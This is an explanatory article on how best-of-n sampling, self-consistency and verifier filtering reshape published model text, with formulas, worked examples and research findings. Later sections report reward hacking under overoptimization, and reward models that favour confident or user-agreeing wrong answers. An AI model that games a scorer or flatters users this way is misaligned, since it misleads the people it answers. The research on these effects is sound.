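# Best-of-n sampling, self-consistency and verifier-based filtering, and how they change the text that language models publish

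## What does it mean to select one answer from several?

Best-of-n sampling, self-consistency and verifier-based filtering are ways to choose among several texts that a language model has written for the same prompt. Best-of-n sampling returns the text with the highest score. Self-consistency returns the most common answer. Verifier-based filtering keeps only the texts that pass a check. Engineers use these methods to get better answers from a model without changing it, and to pick good examples for training the next one.

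Readers normally see only the selected text. They may see an answer that the model writes once in twenty attempts and never see its most common one. Published text can therefore be a poor guide to what the model tends to write, and how poor depends on who or what selected it.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out:

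p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and each answer it writes is one draw from that distribution. Two draws will usually differ in wording or substance.

A setting called temperature, T, controls how varied the draws are. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, T = 1 leaves them unchanged, T = 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, and T = 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. At T = 0, by convention, the program always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so repeated attempts give essentially the same text.

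Selecting one answer from several helps only if the answers differ. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) got the best results with a temperature of 0 when their model had one guess at each problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred. They also found that training can reduce variety. With repeated passes over the same practice problems, the model's single guesses kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in a hundred guesses fell, because the model had become overconfident and its guesses too similar. They therefore trained the model that produced candidates for only two passes.

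### Three rules for choosing

The reference model is the model that writes the answers, treated as a probability distribution over answers before any selection. The answers it writes to one prompt are called candidates.

Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict which texts people prefer or which are correct. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs on pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post. People marked the better summary in each pair, and training adjusted the scores until the gap between two of them predicted the odds of the human choice. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means that people should prefer the higher-scoring summary about 73% of the time. As Liu and colleagues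 point out, such comparisons determine only the differences between scores. A reward model trained this way can therefore rank candidates, but it has no built-in threshold for a good enough text.

Self-consistency needs no second model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many chains of thought from a model, each consisting of written reasoning followed by a final answer. The method counts the final answers and returns the most common one, without considering the reasoning behind it. They hypothesized that correct chains reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do, even when their reasoning differs. This holds only if the model's mistakes don't lead to the same wrong answer.

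They also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the chain, adjusted for length. On GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that Cobbe and colleagues had published, the weighted vote was right 74.1% of the time and the plain count 74.4%. The weights made almost no difference because the model rated its chains as about equally likely, whether they were right or wrong. Agreement between chains carried information that the model's probabilities lacked. The method needs answers that a program can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Essays rarely match word for word, so voting on them would require a way to measure whether they agree.

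The third rule, verifier-based filtering, keeps every candidate that a verifier accepts. A verifier is anything that can accept or reject a candidate, such as a test suite for code, a proof checker, a trained model or a person. Any number of candidates may pass, and if none do, the program can keep drawing more until one does.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking, which picks the best of a set of candidates, from verification, which checks each candidate separately against a criterion of correctness. Best-of-n sampling is ranking, so it always returns an answer, even when all n candidates are bad, whereas a verifier can reject them all. Ranking a mediocre answer will select it if the other candidates are worse but not if one is better, while a verifier's result for that answer doesn't depend on the others.

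Researchers use the words more loosely than this. The "verifier" of Cobbe and colleagues outputs the probability that a solution is correct, and their system returns the solution with the highest probability, so it is doing best-of-n sampling. The same model would be a filter if the system kept only solutions above a cut-off, say 90%. "Rejection sampling" also has more than one meaning. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) use it for best-of-n in *WebGPT*, while Stroebl and colleagues use it for filtering against a verifier.

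### Measuring the effect

Selection turns one distribution over texts into another, and KL divergence measures how far the new one has moved from the reference model. Write p for the reference model's distribution and q for the distribution after selection. For each text, take the logarithm of q/p, then average over the texts that selection returns:

KL(q, p) = Σ q(text) × ln( q(text) / p(text) )

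KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a model writes each of two answers half the time and selection always returns the first, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If selection doesn't change the probabilities, the divergence is zero. A large divergence isn't inherently good or bad, but it is a sign of risk when a reward model supplies the score. Stiennon and colleagues mostly used their scores for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself towards outputs that score well. They subtracted a penalty for KL divergence, partly to keep the new summaries close to the kind the reward model had seen in training.

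Win rate is how often judges prefer a selected answer to an ordinary answer from the reference model, so 50% means they had no overall preference. Nakano and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. People preferred the best of 64 answers to an ordinary answer from the same model 68% of the time.

A preferred answer can be wrong, so for questions with a right answer researchers often report coverage instead of preference. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of k candidates is correct. It is also called pass@k and, in the work of Cobbe and colleagues, test@N. If every draw has a one-in-ten chance of being right, ten independent draws give coverage of about 65%. Coverage counts a problem as solved even if the selection rule then returns one of the wrong candidates, so it is an upper limit on what any rule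 could achieve with those candidates. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), from Microsoft Research, concludes that where a model gains from repeated sampling, at least one correct path to the answer exists, and stronger verification could exploit it further.

A false positive is a wrong or bad candidate that the verifier accepts. Suppose a model is right in 10 of 100 draws, and the verifier accepts all 10 right answers and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. Nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the verifier rejected 90% of the errors, and drawing more candidates from the same model does not improve the proportion. Some false positives are harder to detect. Cobbe and colleagues labeled solutions by the final number alone, so some of their "correct" solutions reached the right number through flawed reasoning.

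One example will serve to compare the rules. A question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model writes them with these frequencies:

| Answer | Share of draws | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | wrong |
| B | 25% | wrong, but better than A |
| C | 5% | right |

Suppose someone who asks a model a question once will probably get a wrong answer, A, and will get the right answer one time in twenty. A misreads the question from the start, while another wrong answer, B, might use a sound method but slip in the last line. Best-of-n sampling, self-consistency and verifier-based filtering treat this question differently, although they use the same model.

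### Origins, 2020 to 2022

Ranking outputs by a learned score predates large language models, and Stiennon and colleagues took their approach to reward modeling from work on ordering search results. They used best-of-n sampling only in a side experiment, as a quick way to compare scorers. Human judges rated summaries chosen by their reward model higher than those chosen by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. A year later, Nakano and colleagues made best-of-n their main method. People preferred their best-of-64 answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Best-of-64 answers were also preferred to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning against the same reward model. One explanation they offered is that a system with many attempts can visit more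 websites and evaluate what it found with hindsight.

Cobbe and colleagues applied the idea to mathematics in 2021. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a verifier on the labels. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem. This improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. In 2022, Wang and colleagues showed that choosing the most common final answer could also improve accuracy substantially, without a verifier. With 40 chains of reasoning per problem, this method, called self-consistency, raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4%, with no extra training or human labels. Both procedures are still used, though the scores are dated.

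### Where selection happens now

Selection is most visible at inference, when a model answers a user or takes a benchmark. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) distinguishes serial computation, in which a reasoning model spends extra computation on one long chain of thought, from parallel computation, in which several independent chains are sampled and one answer is chosen by majority vote, a second model's check or a learned score. On GPQA, a test of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% with a scoring model and the computation of 256 independent samples. The scoring model kept improving results beyond the point where majority voting stopped helping. Anthropic left this method out of the released product, so customers received answers produced without it.

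Google was soon selling something close to it. In August 2025, OODA Loop's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* reported that subscribers to a $250-a-month plan would get a mode that explores several ideas at once and uses the outputs to choose the best answer. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) announced the next version that December. Doshi, a product director at Google, credited "advanced parallel reasoning" for its results, including 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

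Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports that the February 2026 version scored 84.6% on the same puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The difference can't all be credited to selection, because the newer mode also runs on a newer underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind does not explain in its account of the results how the mode settles on one answer. The mode could rank finished candidates, vote, or merge several lines of thought into a new text, and each method would change the distribution of published text differently.

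Developers also use selection before a model's release, to create its training data. They have a model write many solutions, keep those that pass a check, and train on them. This is called rejection sampling fine-tuning. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes its use for training verifiers as well. Stroebl and colleagues note that reasoning models rely on data selected this way, so an imperfect verifier can put mislabeled examples into the training set.

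People often do the selecting themselves. Someone who regenerates a draft until they like the result, then posts it, is running best-of-n sampling with their own taste as the score, and usually nobody records n. OpenAI has built a product feature around a similar choice. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* reported that in October 2026 the company began letting eligible ChatGPT Pro subscribers have several agents work on one request at the same time, then inspect the results when the agents finish.

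## How does best-of-n sampling change what a model writes?

Best-of-n sampling returns high-scoring texts more often, and low-scoring texts less often, than the model would on its own. The size of the change depends on n and on how each text ranks among the model's own draws, and a short formula gives each text's new probability from these two values.

### The probability of each text

For a text y, let F(y) be the chance that one draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two texts have the same score, F(y) − F⁻(y) is the model's probability of writing y.

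The winner of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which happens with probability F(y)^n. By the same argument, the winner scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)^n. Subtracting one from the other leaves the cases in which y itself wins:

P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this for scores without ties. If several texts tie and the program picks among the tied candidates at random, the formula gives the texts' combined probability, which is divided among them in proportion to their original probabilities.

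In the example of answers A, B and C, suppose the scorer ranks them correctly, with A lowest and C highest. Then F is 0.70 for A, 0.95 for B and 1 for C. With four candidates, A wins with probability 0.70⁴, or 24%. B wins with probability 0.95⁴ − 0.70⁴, or 57%, and C with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. Larger values of n continue the movement:

| Candidates (n) | A (wrong) | B (wrong, but better) | C (right) |
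|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 4 | 24% | 57% | 19% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | under 0.1% | 4% | 96% |

As n grows, B first becomes more common, then less common as C replaces it. Someone who saw only best-of-4 answers would conclude that the model usually answers B, and someone who saw only best-of-16 answers would think it is usually right, although the model is right in only one of twenty attempts. The result also depends on the scorer. If the scorer ranked B above C, best-of-16 would return the right answer 0.7% of the time, compared with 5% for a single draw.

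Best-of-n sampling can make a text at most n times as likely. It can return a text only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most n times the model's probability of writing it in a single draw. In the example, C becomes 3.7 times as likely with 4 candidates and 11 times as likely with 16. With 16 candidates, an answer that the model writes once in a million attempts has at most a 16 in a million chance of being returned, and an answer that the model never writes is never returned.

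Best-of-n has no matching limit on how rare it can make a text. A is about 210 times less likely under best-of-16 than in a single draw. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses a simpler version of the formula for long answers, where any exact wording is very improbable. If a text outscores a share u of the model's draws, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). With 16 candidates, the best texts become 16 times as likely, texts at the 83rd percentile keep about the same probability, and a text of median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely. With 4 candidates, the median text becomes only half as likely. Going from 4 to 16 candidates therefore does much more to remove ordinary texts than to promote excellent ones.

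### How far the distribution moves

Since no text becomes more than n times as likely, the KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed ln n. A tighter figure follows from the simplified formula. The log of each text's multiplier is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and among winning texts the average of ln u is −1/n, so the average comes to

ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues proved that this figure is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, though researchers had for years reported it as the divergence itself. In the A, B, C example, the true divergence at n = 4 is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16, the values are 1.58 and 1.84. As n grows further, the formula increases without limit, but the true divergence levels off at ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, because best-of-n already returns C almost every time.

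Their example is a model that outputs heads or tails with equal probability, where heads scores higher. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n samples are tails, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16.

The formula is accurate when the n candidates are unlikely to include the same text twice. If the model's most likely text has probability δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for an essay but may be large for a one-word answer. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that, at about 20 candidates, the formula gave a result well above the true value. Studies that used it on prompts with few likely answers therefore overstated how much best-of-n had changed the model's output and understated the improvement per nat.

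Win rate has a similar bound, n/(n + 1). If n + 1 texts are drawn and one is set aside as the opponent, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the opponent beats the best of the other n only once in n + 1 times. Ties pull the win rate below this bound. In the coin example, best-of-n almost always returns heads when n is large, but the opponent is also heads half the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate approaches 75% as n grows. In the A, B, C example, the win rate is 74% at n = 4, where the bound is 80%, and 91% at n = 16, where the bound is 94%.

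These win rates assume that the judge uses the same score as the selector, which human judges don't. With a shared score, a best-of-64 answer would beat an ordinary one at most 98.5% of the time, but people preferred the best-of-64 answers of Nakano and colleagues only 68% of the time.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the method that Stiennon and colleagues mostly used, also makes high-scoring texts more common. In the usual version, which Liu and colleagues describe, training tries to maximize

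average score − τ × KL(q, p)

where p is the reference model, q is the trained model and τ sets the price of moving away from p. This objective has an exact solution, the exponentially tilted distribution:

q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

Here r(y) is the score of y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For any q, the objective equals τ ln Z − τ × KL(q, q*). The first term does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when q = q*.

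Best-of-n and tilting both reweight the reference model in favor of high scores, but tilting depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while best-of-n depends only on their order. If C's score rose from 2 to 10, the tilted distribution would give C far more weight, but best-of-n would return it just as often as before.

In this comparison, A, B and C have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the strength of the tilt is chosen to give it the same KL divergence as best-of-4, 0.46 nats. The table also includes a tilt that uses each answer's rank instead of its score. An answer's rank is the share of the model's draws that it beats, with ties counting half.

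| Distribution | A | B | C | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.35 | 50% |
| Best-of-4 | 24% | 57% | 19% | 0.95 | 73.9% |
| Tilted by score | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.99 | 72.6% |
| Tilted by rank | 24% | 56% | 20% | 0.96 | 73.9% |

Tilting by score gives the highest average score possible at this divergence. It returns both the right answer and the worst answer more often than best-of-4 does. Best-of-4 has a higher win rate than tilting by score and almost matches tilting by rank.

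The match with the tilt by rank holds beyond this example. Gui and colleagues prove that tilting by rank gives the highest possible win rate for any given KL divergence, and that best-of-n comes very close to it. For long texts, their formulas give a maximum win rate of 80.4% at the divergence of best-of-4, and best-of-4 reaches 80.0%. At n = 16 the gap is about a hundredth of a percentage point. Best-of-n is nearly optimal in the sense that no other method can win many more comparisons, judged by the same score, while staying as close to the reference model.

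Best-of-n is a little further from the optimum if the goal is a high average score. If scores follow a normal distribution, tilting raises the average by √(2 × KL) standard deviations, which is the most any method can achieve at a given KL divergence. At the divergence of best-of-16, this limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 reaches 1.77. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that experiments found this square-root relationship for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning before theorists showed that it was an upper limit.

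Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that best-of-n and the tilted distribution become equivalent as texts get longer. Their proof assumes that the model draws each token independently of the others and that the score is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, relaxed the independence assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones. Real reward models score whole answers, so the assumption about scores is still strong.

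The number of candidates in these proofs is also unrealistic, because it grows exponentially with the length of the text. At a modest 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens would require e¹⁰, or about 22,000, candidates. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also found that, for a single draw from a continuous range of outputs, the two distributions are exactly equal only when the scores follow an exponential curve that rises to a maximum and stops. The theorems therefore help explain why best-of-n competes so well with reinforcement learning, but they don't show that the two methods return the same texts at n = 16.

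Choosing among the candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, can bring the output closer to the tilted distribution than always choosing the top-scoring one. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes a method called soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled score. If the scaling stays fixed as n grows, the divergence between the method's output distribution and the tilted distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

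A sampler can instead return the first candidate whose score passes a threshold. Beirami and colleagues conclude that this method gets more from a given amount of computation, while best-of-n changes the model's output distribution less for the same gain. For example, if the threshold admits the top 10% of draws, the accepted text has a win rate of 95% at a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, after ten draws on average. Best-of-19 reaches the same win rate at 2.0 nats but always needs 19 draws.

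How much these effects matter depends on whether the score is worth maximizing. Earlier theory found best-of-n suboptimal for average true reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead measured win rate according to true preferences, not the reward model's. They argue that this is the better measure when people supply only comparisons, since the numerical size of a "true" reward then has little meaning. If the reward model ranks typical pairs of answers nearly as people would, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, though too large an n still leads to reward hacking.

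### Why other traits move too

KL divergence doesn't show which kinds of answers have become more likely. A reward model may give higher scores to long answers, confident answers or answers with many headings, and best-of-n will return more of them, even if nobody wanted that.

A simple model shows how much. Suppose that, across a model's answers to one prompt, the score and some trait such as length both follow normal distributions and have correlation ρ. Selection looks only at the score, so it moves the trait only through that correlation:

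average shift in the trait = ρ × average shift in the score

both measured in standard deviations. The highest of 4 scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 16 is 1.77 above it, and the highest of 64 is 2.34 above it. A trait with a correlation of 0.3 therefore shifts by 0.31, 0.53 and 0.70 standard deviations.

A shift of 0.53 standard deviations is easy to miss in a single text, because the average selected answer is only as long as an ordinary answer at the 70th percentile. The shift is clearer at the extremes, where about 12% of best-of-16 answers are as long as the longest 5% of the model's ordinary answers. The spread in length shrinks by only about 3%, so selected answers vary almost as much as ordinary ones.

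Human-judged quality is also correlated with the score. Under the same model, the 68% win rate that Nakano and colleagues measured at n = 64 corresponds to a correlation of just under 0.3. This figure counts the judges' inconsistency as part of the mismatch between score and quality. A side effect with the same correlation would grow as fast as the judged quality.

### Length

Length is the side effect that researchers have studied most. The preference for longer answers comes partly from the data used to train reward models. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) examined a preference dataset in which the longer answer was preferred in 58% of pairs, so a reward model could do better than chance just by favoring length.

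Estimates of this effect depend on whether the correlation between score and length is measured across prompts or within each one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts, and scored them with five reward models. The average absolute correlation between score and length was 0.32 when they pooled all the answers, but 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. The pooled figure is higher partly because some prompts call for longer answers and also tend to get higher scores. Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so the smaller figure is the relevant one. Under the normal model, it implies a shift in length of about 0.23 standard deviations at n = 64, compared with 0.74 for the pooled figure.

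The within-prompt correlation between answer length and score was positive for four of the five reward models. It was +0.17 for the oldest, a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, and between +0.07 and +0.13 for three newer ones. For the fifth, from the Allen Institute for AI, it was −0.06, so best-of-n with that scorer would slightly shorten answers.

In a separate test on school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues compared concise correct solutions with padded versions nearly three times as long. The DeBERTa model scored the padded versions higher, while several newer models penalized them, sometimes so heavily that a short wrong solution outscored a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and some overcorrected.

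Correcting the scores afterwards can have the same problem. An existing method that adjusts for length across all prompts cut the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04, but within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers. Fein and colleagues removed a direction associated with length from each reward model's internal activations, which reduced the within-prompt figure to 0.04. On mathematics problems, this technique raised best-of-64 accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias was evidently not the main reason these scorers chose wrong answers.

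Studies that measured the selected texts directly also found modest effects. In *PIKA* (2025), a project that built training data from generated answers, a reward model chose among five candidates for each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers averaged 5,343 characters, 7.5% more than the rejected ones, which averaged 4,969. The longest candidate won 30.8% of the time, against the 20% expected by chance. *PIKA* reasonably concludes that length was not the dominant factor, but longer answers still had a noticeable advantage. Gui and colleagues found that best-of-8 changed the length of dialogue answers little, while methods that trained the model to reach a similar win rate changed it much more.

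The kind of prompt used in training also affects answer length, at least in reinforcement learning. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained copies of one model against a reward model on different sets of prompts, then gave them open-ended questions. The original model's answers averaged 668 tokens. Training on chat prompts raised this to 729, while training on mathematics prompts cut it to 400. On mathematics questions, every trained version's answers stayed fairly close to the original model's length. Reward models therefore don't always make answers longer, and the effect of best-of-n on length has to be measured for each combination of scorer, model and prompts.

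### Confidence, agreement and style

The evidence on tone is more consistent. Fein and colleagues added hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to knowledge and reasoning questions. A good scorer might reasonably rate a correct answer higher without the hedge, but it should rate a wrong answer higher with it. All five reward models rated wrong answers higher without it. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Best-of-n with these scorers would favor confident wording even when doubt is justified.

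They also tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt. The reward models gave that wrong answer the highest score between 24% and 63% of the time. The older DeBERTa model was the worst, but the Allen Institute's model, which is much more accurate overall, still scored the wrong answer highest in 58% of cases. Removing a single direction from the activations, which had worked for length and hedging, didn't fix this, because it reduced agreement with users whether they were right or wrong.

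Some scorers give higher rewards to text in the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each text was of one model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the text's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. These figures pool many prompts, so the correlation among candidates for one prompt may be smaller, as with length.

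The tests of hedging and agreement used answers constructed by the researchers, so they show what the scorers favor but not how often that preference affects published text. The frequency depends on the candidates the model generates. If a model hedges in half of its answers to a question, best-of-16 can remove nearly all the hedging, but if it hedges in all of them, there is no confident answer to select.

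### Variety

Picking the best of several answers usually makes a model's output less varied when a single prompt has many possible answers. If a model could write a very large number of texts with equal probability, best-of-16 would reduce the effective number by a factor of about six, and best-of-4 by a factor of about two. There are so many possible essays that a sixfold reduction could still leave plenty of different wordings.

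When there are few possible answers, best-of-n can increase variety before reducing it. In the A, B, C example, two single draws differ 45% of the time. Two runs of best-of-4 differ 58% of the time, because selection shifts probability from the most likely answer, A, to B and C. The rate then falls to 50% for best-of-16 and 7% for best-of-64, where nearly every run returns C. Whether a given n narrows the output therefore depends on whether the model's most likely answer is also the one the scorer rates highest.

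Variety across a whole collection of texts is a separate matter, because different prompts still produce different answers. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) measured it in watermarked texts from Llama 3.1 8B, using the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words). A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that identifies generated text. Best-of-2 raised the ratio slightly, from 0.100 to 0.103 with one kind of watermark and from 0.103 to 0.106 with another.

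This result is reassuring only about vocabulary under mild selection. Choosing between two candidates is the mildest selection possible, and the ratio doesn't measure what the words mean. Answers to every prompt could become more confident and more likely to agree with the user without reducing the collection's range of words.

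## When does choosing the highest score make answers worse?

Increasing n improves the true quality of best-of-n answers as long as higher-scoring answers are better on average, and lowers it if the highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them. The score rises in both cases. When it rises because of the scorer's errors while true quality stalls or falls, this is called reward hacking. Under best-of-n, this happens without the model learning to exploit the scorer, because a larger batch of the same kinds of candidates is more likely to include one that the scorer overrates.

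### Quality plus error

Each score can be treated as a sum:

score = quality + error

The candidate with the highest total usually has above-average quality and an error in its favor. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how the two share the credit when they are independent and both follow normal distributions:

expected lead in quality = lead in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

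Suppose answer quality and scoring error each have a standard deviation of one point. The highest of 16 scores is then 2.5 points above average, with 1.25 points coming from quality and 1.25 from error. With a perfect scorer, the chosen answer would be 1.77 points better than average.

Normally distributed, independent errors in the score reduce the benefit of choosing the highest-scoring answer, but they never make answers worse on average, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, so they concluded that such errors could not be the whole explanation.

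### Rare but large errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how average quality changes when a rule keeps only answers scoring above a threshold and that threshold rises. It shows that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

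If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the kept answers eventually returns to that of an ordinary answer as the score threshold rises. This happens because extreme errors are far more common than extreme quality, so they account for nearly all the top scores. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the error's tail is instead slightly lighter than exponential, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps growing with the threshold.

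Suppose, for example, that a scorer measures quality perfectly, except that it gives one answer in 1,000 an undeserved bonus of 10 points, whatever its quality. The table compares this scorer with a perfect one and with the scorer above, whose normal errors vary as much as quality does. It shows the average quality of the answer that best-of-n returns, in standard deviations above an ordinary answer.

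| Candidates (n) | Perfect scorer | Normal errors | Rare 10-point bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 2.20 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 4,000 | 3.62 | 2.56 | 0.98 |

With the rare bonus, quality peaks at about 2.3 with 130 candidates, then falls as more batches include an answer that gets the bonus. Yet this scorer orders 99.9% of ordinary pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the scorer with normal errors. Accuracy on ordinary pairs, a common test of reward models, therefore doesn't show how many candidates a scorer can rank before quality falls.

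Unlike heavy-tailed errors, the bonus is limited to 10 points. Quality would therefore recover with a very large n, because many answers would have the bonus and the best of them would score highest.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in real reward models. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings of tokens. The highest-scoring one they found had a probability of about e^−1340 under the Llama model, so best-of-n would in practice never draw it.

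Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. The theorems about thresholds also assume that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say is probably false in practice. A reward model may overrate wrong answers in particular, as when it favors answers that agree with a user's mistake. Quality can then fall even if no single scoring error is large.

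### The curve that Gao and colleagues measured

Collecting enough human ratings to trace the rise and fall in quality would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated the scores from this "gold" model as true quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A proxy then chose the answer it scored highest out of n answers from a GPT-3 model, and the gold model scored that answer.

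The gold score first rose with n and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, calculated from n with the usual formula, the gain over a single draw closely followed

gain = d × (α − βd)

Here α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

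The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For example, if quality peaks at 19 candidates, or 2 nats, best-of-n becomes no better than a single draw at 8 nats, or about 8,100 candidates. Going from 19 candidates to 38 would lose only about 2% of the peak gain, while going to 1,000 would lose about half. A moderate overshoot therefore lowers quality only slightly, although doubling the number of candidates doubles the computation needed to generate them.

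Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of the model that wrote the answers. The larger one gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

These experiments measured how far small reward models depart from a larger "gold" model of the same family. They could not detect errors that the gold model shared with the smaller ones, so they may understate how soon human-judged quality starts to fall.

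Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the approach with newer and larger models to find out how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and their largest training set had 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain grows roughly as

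√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. The formula fitted their results closely, with R² between 97% and 99%.

In one theoretical model, the qualities of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. M pairwise comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others. Even if the comparisons revealed the best of those answers, its lead over an average answer would grow only as the square root of the logarithm of M. Beyond that point, moving away from the reference model gains nothing and risks reward hacking. The bounds proved for this model imply that ten times as many comparisons would support between about three and ten times as many candidates, but the gain in quality would be much smaller.

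### A test with known answers

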